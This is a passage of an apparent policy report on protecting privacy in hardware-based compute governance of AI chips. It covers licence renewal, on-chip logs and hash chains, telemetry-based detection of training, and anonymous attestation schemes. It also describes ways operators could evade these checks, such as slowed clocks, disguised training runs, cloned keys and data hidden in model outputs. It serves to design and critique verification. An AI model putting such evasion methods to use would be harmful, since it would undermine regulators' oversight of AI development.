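Owners could hide their restarts by sending the same number of nonces every day, filling any gaps with random numbers. The authorizer could not distinguish these from real nonces, which would protect an honest owner's privacy but also let a dishonest owner fill the gaps with a smuggler's nonces. Cryptographers have proposed anonymous tokens that each chip can spend only a limited number of times, which would apply the cap to chips instead of owners.

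### One message for every chip

Chips could also renew their licences without sending anything. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* proposes renewing the firmware that checks compliance through "periodic broadcast updates", and a licence could work the same way. The authorizer would publish one signed message with an expiry date. Every chip would check the signature and run until its own clock reached that date. An owner could receive the message by satellite or carry it into the building on a disk.

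As with any broadcast update, the authorizer learns nothing about the chips that receive the message. It therefore can't detect stolen chips, which accept the same message as lawful ones, or chips whose owners have disabled the check.

Broadcast licences also depend heavily on the chip's clock. A chip that uses a rising licence number or a fresh nonce can recognise an old licence without knowing the date, but a chip that relies on broadcasts needs its clock to do so. If the owner makes that clock run at half speed, a 30-day licence lasts for 60 days.

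The authorizer can still stop every chip by publishing no new licences. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes offline licensing as a "pause button" for dangerous AI development, and broadcasting licences would be enough to make a general pause possible.

The renewal message could also stop some individual chips if it included a list of device IDs that must shut down and each chip checked the list for its own ID. An owner could not remove an ID, because the signature covers the whole message, and withholding the message would only let the old licence expire. This would deal with a stolen chip whose owner had reported the theft, without requiring any other chip to identify itself. It would not help with smuggling by the registered owner, who has no reason to report anything.

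The table compares the least that each design discloses when the authorizer asks for nothing extra.

| Kind | Licence for a named chip | Licence for random nonces | Broadcast licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The exact chip and its owner | The owner, but not the chip | Nothing |
| Location | Nothing, apart from any network address | Nothing, apart from any network address | Nothing |
| Time | The date of each renewal | The date of each renewal, and restarts | Nothing |
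| Amount | An upper limit for each chip | A rough upper limit for each owner | Nothing |
| Content | Nothing, if the meter counts clock cycles | Nothing | Nothing |
| Can the authorizer refuse one stolen chip? | Yes | No | Only by publishing its ID |

### How long should a licence last?

A shorter licence gives the authorizer tighter control, because a chip that is refused a new licence can keep running until its old one expires. But in any design that requires a request for each new licence, a shorter licence also means more frequent contact. For a chip that runs all year, halving the term halves the longest delay before a refusal takes effect and doubles the number of contacts.

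| Length of licence | Renewals a year for each chip | Longest time a refused chip can run |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4 | 90 days |
| 7 days | 52 | 7 days |
| 12 hours | 730 | 12 hours |

The authorizer learns little more than that a chip still exists if the chip renews its licence four times a year. With 730 renewals a year, it could see when individual projects start and end, much as it could with frequent attestation. A broadcast licence avoids this trade-off because even an hourly message reveals nothing about the chips that receive it.

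Longer licences are also more practical. For the 2025 design, Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that owners have time to restore a broken connection or send the nonces by another route. In the 2024 design, the safest way to record a used licence is to burn one of the chip's fuses, and the chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses and a service life of five years, each licence would have to last an average of 18 days.

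Spare licences lengthen the term in practice. An owner who holds three unused weekly licences as well as the current one can keep running the chip for up to four weeks after the authorizer refuses a renewal, so the authorizer should treat the term as four weeks.

A fixed schedule would make renewals less revealing. If every owner requested the same number of licences for every chip on the first of the month, including chips in storage, the licensing authority could learn the size of each fleet but not when it was busy. This works for licences tied to named chips, because an owner can keep spare licences for restarts, but not for licences tied to random nonces, because a block's nonce does not exist until the chip has powered on.

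### What copy protection showed

The entertainment industry faced a similar choice when it began to sell music, films and books as files. *Privacy Engineering for Digital Rights Management Systems* (Feigenbaum, Freedman and colleagues, 2001) compares ways of enforcing copyright on a customer's own computer and examines how each would affect privacy if it worked as intended. The paper analyses designs rather than measuring what companies collected, but it shows that privacy depends most on whether the customer has to keep going back to the seller.

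If the seller transfers the file and its usage rules once, the customer's computer can enforce the rules from then on, and the customer can use the file offline in private. The seller knows what the customer bought but not how often they played it. If the seller ties the file to particular devices, it needs periodic contact, because people replace devices and expect their purchases to keep working. The seller then has to keep a record of each customer's devices and can track the customer to some extent. Tying the file to a person who must prove their identity on any device is worse for privacy, since the seller could collect a complete history of what that person watched, read and heard.

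A licence for a named chip is like the device-tied file, except that the rule itself requires renewal, whereas the file needs renewing only on the occasions when equipment changes. A broadcast licence is more like the one-time transfer, because the owner never has to report back.

Feigenbaum and colleagues also doubted that cryptography alone would solve the problem. If a customer bought an anonymous token and spent it a moment later, anyone who saw both events could connect them by their timing. The same could happen with anonymous chip licences if an authorizer received a request from a company just before that company's data centre began to draw more power.

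Their partial answer was to separate the identity of a device from the identity of its user. A seller needs to recognise a compromised device to block it, but does not always need the user's name. For AI chips, one organisation could hold the list of device IDs and another the list of owners, and they could combine the two only when a chip was missing. This would protect privacy less than it seems to, because few organisations own thousands of AI chips, so the size of a fleet might reveal its owner.

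Their warning about later use applies more strongly. Companies had legitimate reasons to collect data, such as billing and preventing fraud, but a merger or bankruptcy could change who held the data and how they used it. They advised designers to start with the smallest possible exchange of information, since adding a flow later is much easier than removing one.

### The power to refuse

An authorizer that receives only random numbers can still refuse to sign any more of them until the owner supplies something else. An owner whose chips are about to stop working would find this demand hard to resist.

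Many proposals already attach conditions of this kind. In Petrie's 2024 design, the application could require details of the chip's owner, purpose and location. *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, 2024) suggests linking early operating licences to the terms of an export licence, so a reporting duty in the export licence could become a condition for the chip to run. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) presents licences that chips can check entirely offline, but also requires the hardware to attest to its compliance at regular intervals.

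*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes the most revealing condition for renewal. Chips would produce signed certificates about their workloads, for example that a model came from particular code and data, and would lose some functions unless the verifier confirmed receiving the certificates. The owner could not renew the licence without disclosing information about the work, even if the licence itself contained none.

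*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes denying renewal to a chip that has moved to a prohibited country or become linked to a disallowed user. A device ID and a nonce can't show either change, so an authorizer that has to make such decisions will also want location checks and customer records.

Anonymity offers little protection against this pressure. Petrie and colleagues discuss chips that hide their identity when they contact a server to check their location, but concede that an authority could refuse to answer chips that don't identify themselves. An authorizer could also refuse anonymous nonces.

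Guaranteeing that some work will always be possible without a licence would weaken the threat. Petrie and colleagues call this guarantee a baseline ruleset and compare it to a bill of rights. It might permit small clusters, or particular models that authorities have approved as safe. Most chips that only run finished models could then operate without a licence. This has a security drawback, because authorities could not reliably correct a mistake in the baseline if owners could refuse the update. It could also reduce privacy, because if only developers of new models needed a licence, applying for one would disclose that a company was developing a new model.

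Another way is to divide the authority to sign. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which proposes signed computing licences for AI agents, observes that whoever holds the signing key is in effect the governing authority, and suggests sharing the key among representatives, a regulator or an escrow agent. Petrie and colleagues consider licences that need signatures from most of a group of governments, and licences that need a signature from only one of them. Requiring a majority makes it harder for one government to shut down a rival's chips, but more governments may see each request. If one signature is enough, owners can choose which government sees their request, but the most lenient government sets the standard for all.

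Commercial licensing shows that an authority can also collect information without being able to refuse permission. According to Cisco's *Information About Smart Licensing Using Policy*, customers can start using most of the company's licensed software without permission. The device records the use with timestamps, and the customer can report it later. Only export-controlled and enforced licences need Cisco's approval in advance.

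*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a similar separation between rival states. The inspected country would license its own chips through a small set of approving chips known to the verifier. The verifier would monitor all communication with that set, for instance by tapping the network, but could not block a licence. If every chip needed a licence, even a secret data centre would have to get its licences through the monitored set, and the verifier would have a chance to notice it.

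This arrangement removes the verifier's leverage over renewal, but the verifier would still learn about the country's chips. It would see the number and timing of all the country's licences, and the identity of every chip if the licences named the chips. With anonymous nonces it would see only the totals, and would have to compare them with the number of chips the country had declared. The country would also depend on a few approving chips that an enemy might try to destroy, so the proposal recommends keeping authorised spares in highly secure places.

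## What does a readable log on the chip give away, and to whom?

A device log can stay in the building until an authorised person reads it. What that person learns depends on what the chip recorded, how often, and how long it kept the entries. The smallest useful log is a single bit, and the largest would let a reader reconstruct a whole training run.

### From a broken seal to a full record

| What the log holds | What a reader learns about the owner's work | What it can expose |
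|---|---|---|
| A broken-seal flag | Nothing | A break-in that trips a sensor |
| One cumulative counter | The amount of work since the last reading | Work beyond an agreed total |
| Hourly totals | When the chip was busy, and how busy | Work at times the owner did not declare |
| Hashes of model snapshots | Almost nothing until the owner supplies the originals | Training that the owner cannot account for |
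| A full record of computation | The operations, and much of the method behind a model | Most broken rules, given a skilled reader |

To read any of these logs, an inspector also has to learn which chip it came from and, on a site visit, where the chip is.

The flag could be a fuse that the chip blows when a sensor detects that someone has opened its enclosure. The owner can't restore the fuse. But an attack that leaves the enclosure shut, such as disturbing the voltage from outside, may not trip the sensor.

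How much a cumulative counter reveals depends on how often someone reads it. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second can add at most 2.6 × 10²¹ to its counter in 30 days. An inspector who finds an increase of 1.3 × 10²¹ learns that the chip ran at half its capacity on average, but can't tell whether it ran at full speed for 15 days or at half speed for 30. If the inspector could read the counter every hour, it would reveal as much as a log of hourly totals.

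If each chip logs hourly totals, an inspector who comes once a year still collects 8,760 readings from every chip, because the level of detail is set when the chip writes the log.

A full record would describe each kernel, a small program that carries out one step of the work. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a chip may process ten kernels a second and that a kilobyte could describe each one. That comes to 864 megabytes a day for one chip and a gigabyte every second for a cluster of 100,000. They expect that skilled engineers would need a lot of time to audit such logs manually, since an owner could disguise a forbidden job.

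### Snapshots that stay with the owner

A log of hashes is meant to combine the strength of a full record with the privacy of a short one. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the first detailed version for AI chips.

At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly pauses the work and takes a snapshot, copying the model weights from the chip's memory to the owner's storage. It also computes a hash of the weights and keeps it in memory that only the firmware can write to. Because the timing is random, the owner can't swap in harmless weights just before a snapshot. Shavit assumes in the examples that each chip takes one snapshot every ten days on average.

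The owner also keeps a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. When an inspector reads a hash of the weights from a chip, the owner must produce a transcript that accounts for it. No other weights would give the same hash, so the owner can't substitute a different model. If inspectors check enough chips, a large forbidden run should leave at least one hash that the owner can't explain innocently.

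The hash reveals nothing about a private model, because nobody could guess the model's billions of values, but the transcript would reveal nearly everything. Shavit expected owners to refuse to share the transcript, and proposed that they reveal only hashes of it and take part in a joint check that keeps the contents secret. In another version of the design, the chip signs each hash, sends it to a central server, and waits for an acknowledgement before resuming work. This gives the server a live record of when each chip is running.

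Shavit left two problems unsolved. Re-running a training job rarely gives exactly the same weights, and the firmware could not reliably distinguish training from other work, such as climate modelling. In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* made Shavit's idea part of "compute accounting". A data centre would keep a register of its chips' work, and a verifier would re-run some of it in a facility that both sides trust. The owner would then show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne recommended snapshots only where sharing detailed information is acceptable.

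*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), published by an Oxford research group, proposes moving the hashing off the chip. Devices on every cable between a data centre and the outside world hash all the traffic. Only the hashes go to the auditor, and an optical splitter gives the owner a copy of everything sent over that link, so the owner can confirm that nothing else is leaving. The owner stores the traffic. If the auditor challenges a hash, the owner has to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks the data without showing them to the auditor.

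With this arrangement, neither side has to trust a processor the other controls. But it covers only what crosses the data centre's boundary, so it can't directly detect work whose results stay inside. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, an operator with 200,000 GPUs could also hide 40 megabits a second in its models' ordinary answers, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

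The scheme also puts the privacy of the owner's customers at risk, although they are not part of the dispute. To answer a challenge, the owner must keep their requests and the models' replies for as long as the agreement requires. The auditor sees almost none of this archive, but a thief or a court might obtain all of it.

### How a hash chain protects the record

An owner who stores a log might delete an embarrassing entry. A hash chain exposes the deletion because each entry's hash depends on both its own reading and the previous hash.

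Suppose a chip writes down one total a day, in units of 10¹⁸ operations. It can do at most 86 units in a day. It records 40 on Monday, 85 on Tuesday and 38 on Wednesday:

- Monday's hash: h₁ = H(start value, 40)
- Tuesday's hash: h₂ = H(h₁, 85)
- Wednesday's hash: h₃ = H(h₂, 38)

If the owner deletes Tuesday's entry, an inspector who recomputes Wednesday's hash from h₁ and 38 won't get h₃. The inspector also won't get h₃ if the owner changes Tuesday's 85 to 40, because that changes h₂.

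The owner could still recompute every hash after the change and present a new, consistent chain. To prevent this, the chip has to keep the latest hash in memory that the owner can't alter. It also needs a protected count of the entries, because cutting off the end of the log leaves a shorter chain that still looks valid.

A chain can't detect a reading that was false when the chip recorded it. If the owner makes the meter report 40 on a day when the chip did 85, the chain will preserve the 40. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that software under the owner's control reads today's GPU counters and could invent the values or replay them from a permitted job. Their alternative is an auditor-owned probe clamped around the GPU's power cable, but this requires access to the building and probably continuous monitoring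 there.

Chains of small numbers also need protection against guessing. Someone who obtained only h₁ and h₂ could try all 87 possible totals for Tuesday until one gave the right hash. Hashing each reading with a long random number prevents this, provided the owner reveals that number only when opening the entry. Building the chain from these sealed entries instead of the readings lets the owner show an inspector Tuesday's reading without revealing Monday's.

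### Are coarse numbers harmless?

A log of power, temperature or activity contains no weights, data or code, but it may still reveal something about them. The study behind Ansari's 95 per cent figure for recognising AI training is one test of this. Ansari took the figure from *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which warned that it might not hold for the largest AI workloads.

The original experiment, reported in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022), tested how well a classifier could identify which neural network was running. All 3,430 jobs, taken from a computing cluster at MIT, were deep-learning jobs, so the classifier never had to tell AI from other work. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the data as covering ten models in 26 variants, with seven readings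 from each GPU, including power, temperature and memory use.

The result is therefore weaker evidence than Ansari suggests that a regulator could spot AI training, and stronger evidence that a log can reveal content. It also suggests that averaging the readings may not protect the owner. Weiss and colleagues divided each job into 100 periods and kept only the average reading for each, and the best classifiers still reached 95 per cent. In a 100-hour job, each average would cover an hour. Tang and colleagues reduced a minute of readings to 28 numbers and identified the network 93 per cent of the time.

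Both results probably overstate how well the method works. The classifiers chose from a fixed list of networks in their training data, and a company's new model would not be on that list. Many jobs also ran on several GPUs at once, and Weiss and colleagues don't report keeping recordings from the same job together when they split the data for training and testing, so the test set may have contained near-copies of training examples.

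Better evidence on recognising training came in 2026. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine standard readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. The runs included AI training, finished models answering queries, and unrelated work such as video rendering. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy, and was almost as accurate with five seconds of readings as with thirty. When someone had disguised the training, detection fell to as low as 43 per cent for the hardest unfamiliar disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp separated training, use of finished models and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy using only the power draw, measured very finely for five seconds.

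Rahman and Tajdari call their readings "privacy-preserving" because they contain none of the developer's information. But similar readings have revealed details of a model, not just whether a GPU is training one. In *Energon* (2025), Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues recorded a GPU's power and temperature about seven times a second for two minutes. From these readings, they identified the family of a known model with over 89 per cent accuracy on average, and settings such as its number of layers with 100 per cent accuracy. Nvidia responded that customers should disable such telemetry for more sensitive uses.

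The model's users are better protected, though not completely. *RouteScan* (2026) found that aggregated GPU telemetry was not enough to reconstruct what users had typed, but it kept weak traces of some medical attributes. Only about half of the classifier's confident guesses about these attributes were right. Fu, Liu and colleagues inferred a user's age from the power draw of a whole GPU in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), but they had to send the same public requests repeatedly and calibrate the readings during the session, which an inspector reading an old log could not do.

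#### Hours and months

Most of these experiments used at least one reading a second, so they don't show that a log of hourly totals would identify a model. Hourly totals would still reveal large training runs. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) found that jobs longer than a day accounted for 70 per cent of the hours that GPUs worked on the same MIT cluster. Each job changed the cluster's power use for as long as it ran. A run that kept 10,000 chips busy for twelve days would appear in each chip's log as 288 busy hours in a row.

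A single total for a month or a year hides all this, but it may also be of little use to an inspector. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much secret work an owner could hide if a verifier knew the declared work and the total energy used. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values and the voltage, and the owner controls all three. From measurements on Nvidia A100 GPUs, they calculated that in the worst case an energy total could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because the hidden work might use a faster number format. A schedule they built to match the expected energy hid work equal to at least 41 per cent of declared capacity.

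The worst case could fall to 5.9 per cent, but only if the verifier could do things such as re-run the declared work under known conditions, which would disclose far more than the energy total. A counter that records operations directly doesn't need to convert from energy, so one yearly figure could be both private and useful, as long as the owner can't tamper with the counter.

### How electricity meters keep a bill private

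Electricity companies face a similar problem with smart meters. Kettles, ovens and washing machines draw power in recognisable patterns, so readings taken every few seconds can reveal when a household wakes up, cooks or goes away. A monthly total reveals little of this, but if the price changes during the day, the company can't calculate the bill from that total alone.

Cryptographers have designed billing schemes that reveal only the total bill. The meter seals each reading with a cryptographic commitment, which hides the number and prevents anyone from changing it later. Some commitments allow arithmetic on the sealed numbers, so the company can apply its prices to the sealed readings and get a sealed bill. If a household uses two units at 10p and three at 30p, it opens only the bill, and the company can check that the total is 110p without learning when the household used the power.

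An AI chip could seal its hourly totals in the same way, and the owner could open only the sum for the year. With a more complex proof, the owner could show that the sum was below a cap without revealing the sum. The inspector would still have to trust the meter, as the electricity company does.

The comparison works less well when an inspector is looking for something suspicious. A bill follows a formula that both sides know in advance, but there is no agreed formula for recognising a disguised training run. Petrie and Aarne suggest having a classifier or a language model read the detailed log on the owner's premises and report only its verdict. If it wrongly flagged the owner's work, the owner might have to reveal that work to prove its innocence. They say the owner could instead show that the classifier makes the same mistake on a different, harmless job.

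### What happens to old entries?

Live reports inform an outsider about each day as it happens, while a log stays in the building by default, which gives the owner more control at first. But an outsider who obtains the log learns about every day it covers at once, including days before anyone had a reason to look. A burglary, a court order or a change of government could expose several years of records.

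Old entries may also become more revealing with time. Petrie and Aarne suggest running improved classifiers over old logs to find violations that earlier versions missed. This should deter owners who can't predict what future classifiers will detect. The improved classifiers would also reveal more about owners who had done nothing wrong.

Limited storage won't force anyone to delete the data. According to *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026), second-by-second logs for a GPU server take up 20 to 100 megabytes a day, and each server in the cluster it examined has more than five terabytes of local storage. At 100 megabytes a day, filling five terabytes would take about 137 years. Any limit on retention therefore has to be a rule, preferably one that the firmware enforces.

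The chip can delete old readings without breaking the hash chain. It erases each reading and its random number but keeps the sealed entry, so an inspector can still confirm that no entry is missing. The readings must last at least until the next inspection. If inspectors come every three months, keeping readings for six months would allow for a late visit. A shorter period protects the owner better, but an inspector who becomes suspicious a year later will find the old readings erased.

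Petrie and Aarne suggest two ways to limit access to the log while its entries exist. The log could stay sealed unless there is an incident, like an aeroplane's black box, or regulators could read it only after a fixed delay. A delay works well for companies, because the timing of a training run is worth much less to a competitor once the model is on sale. It works less well for armed forces, whose cluster sizes may still be secret years later.

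Adding up readings from many chips hides what each one did, but does little to hide a large training run, because thousands of chips start and stop together and the total rises and falls with them. Totals across several companies would hide the run better. *Penrose* (2025) describes a system for collecting GPU performance data from many organisations while protecting their privacy. Such data would help a chip designer learn how its products perform in general. But a regulator usually needs to know whether one company broke a rule, and a total across companies would hide that too.

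Another protection is to encrypt the log and split the key between the owner and the inspector. The chip can generate a random number as one half and combine it with the key to produce the other. Neither half can decrypt the log alone, so a thief who breaks into the inspectorate can't read anyone's log, and an inspector can't read one without the owner's knowledge. But the owner can block an inspection by losing its half. The rules would have to either treat a missing half as a sign of guilt, much as Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate, or leave a spare copy of it with a court.

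### Who may demand the log?

Encryption does not protect an owner if the law can compel them to hand over the key. In the United States, the closest precedent concerns hotel registers. Los Angeles required hotels to record details of their guests, keep them for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. A hotelier who refused could be arrested on the spot. In City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the duty to show the register on demand, by five votes to four. It held that hotels must be able to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before they face a penalty for refusing it.

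The ruling left the authorities with much of their power. The hotels had not challenged the duty to keep the register, and the police could still obtain it with consent, a warrant or an administrative subpoena. The Court also recognised an exception for closely regulated industries, where inspectors may need no warrant, but it named only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running car scrapyards.

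Patel would therefore not prevent a law requiring data centres to keep chip logs, but it would probably prevent one letting inspectors read the logs whenever they liked, unless the courts decided that large-scale AI computing was also closely regulated. A government might avoid the question by making consent to inspection a condition of an export licence.

The level of detail in a log can also matter legally. In Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville (2018), a federal appeals court held that a city searched its residents' homes by collecting electricity readings every 15 minutes, because the readings revealed what happened inside. The court found the search reasonable, partly because the city was not collecting the data to prosecute anyone. A log designed to catch violations would lack that defence, although a data centre has a weaker claim to privacy than a home.

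These protections apply against American authorities. Between rival states, a treaty would give inspectors the right to read a log. Shavit suggests that a country unwilling to admit foreign inspectors could remove the storage drives and send the selected chips to a neutral site.

In Patel, the right to object belonged to the hotels, and their guests were not part of the case. A company that rents chips from a cloud provider is in much the same position as a hotel guest. The provider holds the log and receives any demand for it. Unless the law or the contract requires the provider to warn its customer, it can hand over the record of the customer's work without anyone objecting.

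## Can a chip prove it is untampered without showing which chip it is?

A chip can prove that it is genuine and running approved firmware without identifying itself, and ordinary computers have contained the necessary cryptography for years. The method hides the chip's identity much better than its owner's, because large AI clusters have so few owners.

Today's Nvidia GPUs each sign reports with their own key, which reveals which chip signed. The simplest fix would be to burn the same key into every chip in a batch. A verifier could then tell that some chip in the batch had signed a report, but not which one. But anyone who extracted the key from one chip could imitate all the others, and the maker could not revoke the key without cutting off the whole batch.

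### One public key, many private keys

A group signature scheme gives each member of a group a different private key, but anyone can check any member's signature with a single public key. The verifier learns that a member signed, but not which one. In the standard version, a group manager can "open" any signature to identify the signer.

Ge and Tate describe a related scheme in *A Direct Anonymous Attestation Scheme for Embedded Devices* that is simple enough to follow with small numbers. An issuer, such as the chip maker, publishes two numbers, n and g. Each chip holds a credential made of two more numbers, E and s, chosen so that E^s leaves the same remainder as g when divided by n. Only a chip and the issuer working together can create a valid pair, and the chip keeps s secret.

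Suppose n = 77 and g = 4. One valid credential is E = 53 and s = 7, because 53⁷ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 77. For each signature, the chip picks a new random number b and sends the remainders of T₁ = E^b and T₂ = g^b after division by 77.

| Day | b (secret) | T₁ | T₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 37 | 16 |
| Tuesday | 4 | 60 | 25 |

On both days, T₁ raised to the power s gives T₂. A verifier who doesn't know s can't see that the two pairs came from the same chip. The chip must therefore convince the verifier that it knows a suitable s without revealing it, which cryptographers call a zero-knowledge proof:

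1. The chip picks a random number t and sends T₁^t.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge c.
3. The chip returns w = t − c × s.
4. The verifier checks that T₁^w × T₂^c equals T₁^t.

The check works because T₂^c equals T₁^(s × c), which cancels the −c × s in w. The random t hides s. A similar proof shows that the chip knows b and that b is smaller than s, which stops a cheat from inventing T₁ and T₂ without a credential. With numbers this small, anyone could find s by trial and error, so Ge and Tate suggest a 2,048-bit n.

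To sign an attestation report, the chip computes the challenge itself by hashing the report with T₁, T₂ and the other public values. The signature then covers the firmware measurements and the verifier's nonce, so it fails verification if anyone changes either.

The report must not identify the chip either. Nvidia's current claims include a unique device identifier, which an anonymous version would have to leave out. Even then, a chip with an unusual combination of driver and settings would stand out.

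### Direct anonymous attestation

Computer makers needed this kind of signature for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip in many laptops and desktops. Each TPM has a permanent key, and anyone who saw it could link all of the owner's transactions. The early TPM specification relied on a "privacy certification authority", which checked the permanent key and certified a temporary one. Ge and Tate point out that the authority had to take part every time a TPM made a new key, and that a dishonest or hacked authority could destroy everyone's privacy.

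In 2004, Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published an alternative called direct anonymous attestation (DAA). The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that sets TPM standards, adopted it in version 1.2 of the TPM specification. DAA works like a group signature, but has no manager who can identify the signer from a signature. According to *Enhanced Privacy ID* (Brickell and Li, 2007), the issuer learns a TPM's identity when the TPM enrols, but never learns its private key. The issuer therefore can't recognise the TPM's signatures later.

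The issuer can certify a key it has never seen using a technique related to blind signatures. In the simplest kind of blind signature, the issuer has a public exponent e and a secret exponent d, and signs a number m by computing m^d. To hide m, the chip multiplies it by r^e, where r is random. The issuer signs the product and returns m^d × r. The chip divides by r to get m^d, a valid signature on a number the issuer never saw.

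These designs are easy to get wrong. In *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*, Smyth, Ryan and Chen found a privacy flaw in the original protocol that an attacker could exploit just by watching, and they then repaired it.

#### Linking messages for a day

DAA can optionally make some signatures linkable, to stop one honest chip from answering for many altered ones. With each signature, the chip sends a base B and a pseudonym K = B^f, where f is its secret key, and proves that it computed K correctly. If it picks a new random B each time, nobody can link its signatures. If B is a hash of the verifier's name, the chip always shows that verifier the same K, and each verifier sees a different one.

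Ge and Tate suggest including the date with the verifier's name, so that K changes every day. Suppose a company declares 1,600 GPUs, and a regulator asks each to attest on 5 March. If the regulator receives 1,600 different values of K, at least 1,600 separate keys must have been used. On 6 March it will receive 1,600 new values that it can't match to the old ones. If the company then sells 200 GPUs to another firm, the regulator will see the company's total fall and the buyer's rise, but the signatures won't show whether the same chips moved.

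The regulator still learns the size of the fleet every day, so daily pseudonyms conceal identity but not the largest possible amount of computing.

#### Revoking a chip that nobody can name

If a stolen key becomes public, the issuer can easily revoke it by adding it to a list that verifiers check each new signature against. In the example above, anyone who learns that s = 7 can confirm that 37⁷ gives 16 and 60⁷ gives 25. The same test also links the chip's old signatures, so a verifier that kept them can reconstruct the chip's history.

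A careful thief would keep the stolen key secret, and DAA with random bases would then have no way to revoke it. With named bases, a verifier can block the pseudonym it has seen, but can't help other verifiers recognise the same device.

Brickell and Li, both at Intel, designed Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) to fill this gap. If investigators find that a signature came from a stolen key, they add the signature's B and K to a list. Before accepting a new signature, the verifier sends the list to the device, which must prove in zero knowledge that it did not make any of the listed signatures. A device with the stolen key can't do this. Investigators don't need to know the key or whose it was. However, the device needs a separate proof for each listed signature, so with 1,000 entries, a fleet of 1,600 chips would have to produce 1.6 million proofs at every check.

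This kind of revocation only works once someone has detected misuse of the key. Brickell and Li (2009) acknowledge in *Enhanced Privacy ID* that an extracted key can probably never be revoked if the thief never uses it, but point out that an unused key does no harm.

They also leave stolen devices in the group, because a stolen device is still genuine. That makes sense for checking whether a laptop can protect a film, but export rules often apply to genuine chips that reach prohibited users. The 2007 version also allows revocation on the issuer's recommendation. A chip maker that had recorded which serial number belonged to which enrolment could use this to block a stolen GPU. Targeted revocation therefore needs a record of identity, but the maker can hold that record without including it in every attestation. Chips that are not on the revocation list remain untraceable, even by the issuer.

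### A limit on copies

Anonymous licence renewal needs a way to limit how often each chip requests a renewal. The authorizer could issue each chip a monthly supply of blind-signed tokens, but each token would work only once, so the chip would have to request more each month.

*How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) describes a system in which a device enrols once and can then authenticate up to n times in every period. At enrolment, the issuer signs a secret seed without seeing it. For each authentication, the device calculates a serial number from the seed, the period and a counter that runs from 0 to n − 1. The serial numbers look random, so nobody can link them to each other or to the device. A zero-knowledge proof shows that each serial number came from a signed seed and that the counter was below n.

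A device that authenticates n + 1 times in one period has to repeat a serial number. This reveals its identity because every token also contains a tag, which combines the device's public key with a secret mask and a random number R chosen by the verifier. Real tags use powers, but this example uses addition for simplicity. Suppose each tag is the key plus the mask times R, the public key is 12, and the mask for this serial number is 5. If R is 3, the tag is 12 + 5 × 3 = 27, which could have come from many combinations of key and mask. If the device reuses the serial number with R = 4, the tag is 32. The verifier subtracts the first tag from the second to find the mask, 32 − 27 = 5, and then calculates the key, 27 − 5 × 3 = 12.

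#### One key in three chips

Suppose an owner extracts the key from one chip and copies it to three altered chips, and the limit is one token a day.

| What the three chips do | What verifiers see | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| All three respond on Monday | The same serial number three times | Yes, and the key is exposed |
| They take turns on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday | One new serial number each day | No |
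| Each responds to a different verifier on Monday | One serial number each | Only if the verifiers compare records |
| One responds every day and the others stay silent | One new serial number each day | No |

Chips that don't answer go undetected only if the verifier doesn't expect answers from them. If the owner has declared three chips and only one answers, the verifier will notice that two answers are missing. If each chip also needs a token to renew a one-day licence, taking turns gives the owner only one working chip a day. A chip altered to run without a valid licence would still avoid this limit.

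A higher limit can let more copies go undetected. At three tokens a day, the three chips could coordinate so that each uses a different counter (0, 1 or 2), and they would never repeat a serial number. But a limit of one could expose an honest owner whose chip restarts and loses the record of having used its token. Camenisch and colleagues therefore offer "glitch protection", which allows a set number of repeats over a period such as a year, though a cheat can use this allowance too. Verifiers can link the repeated tokens to each other but don't learn whose they are until the device exceeds the allowance.

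The verifiers also have to agree on the date, because a device that could choose its own date could create extra tokens. If the verifiers reused a date label, honest devices would look like copies.

The scheme needs little enough computation to be practical in a data centre. Camenisch and colleagues count exponentiations, the slowest step in this kind of cryptography. Showing a token takes 35 of them, or 13 if the limit is one per period. An earlier scheme by Damgård, Dupont and Pedersen needed 57 + 68k, where a cheat's chance of success is 1 in 2^k. Reducing that chance to about one in a million requires a k of 20, for a total of 1,417 exponentiations.

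Limited tokens can't detect an owner who destroys one chip to extract its key and then uses the key in a single altered chip, because that chip responds once a day, just as the original would have. But the owner must destroy one chip for each undetected replacement, whereas with fully unlinkable signatures a single key could serve thousands. Limited tokens also don't detect stolen chips, because each still has its own valid seed. A smuggler could mix the stolen chips' requests with a lawful company's without exceeding any limit.

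### Shield, an earlier hybrid

Shield, Michael Rabin and Dennis Shasha's system for preventing software piracy, was an early attempt to combine local enforcement with a check that hid what people were running. They described it in *Preventing Piracy While Preserving Privacy* (Dr. Dobb's, 2005).

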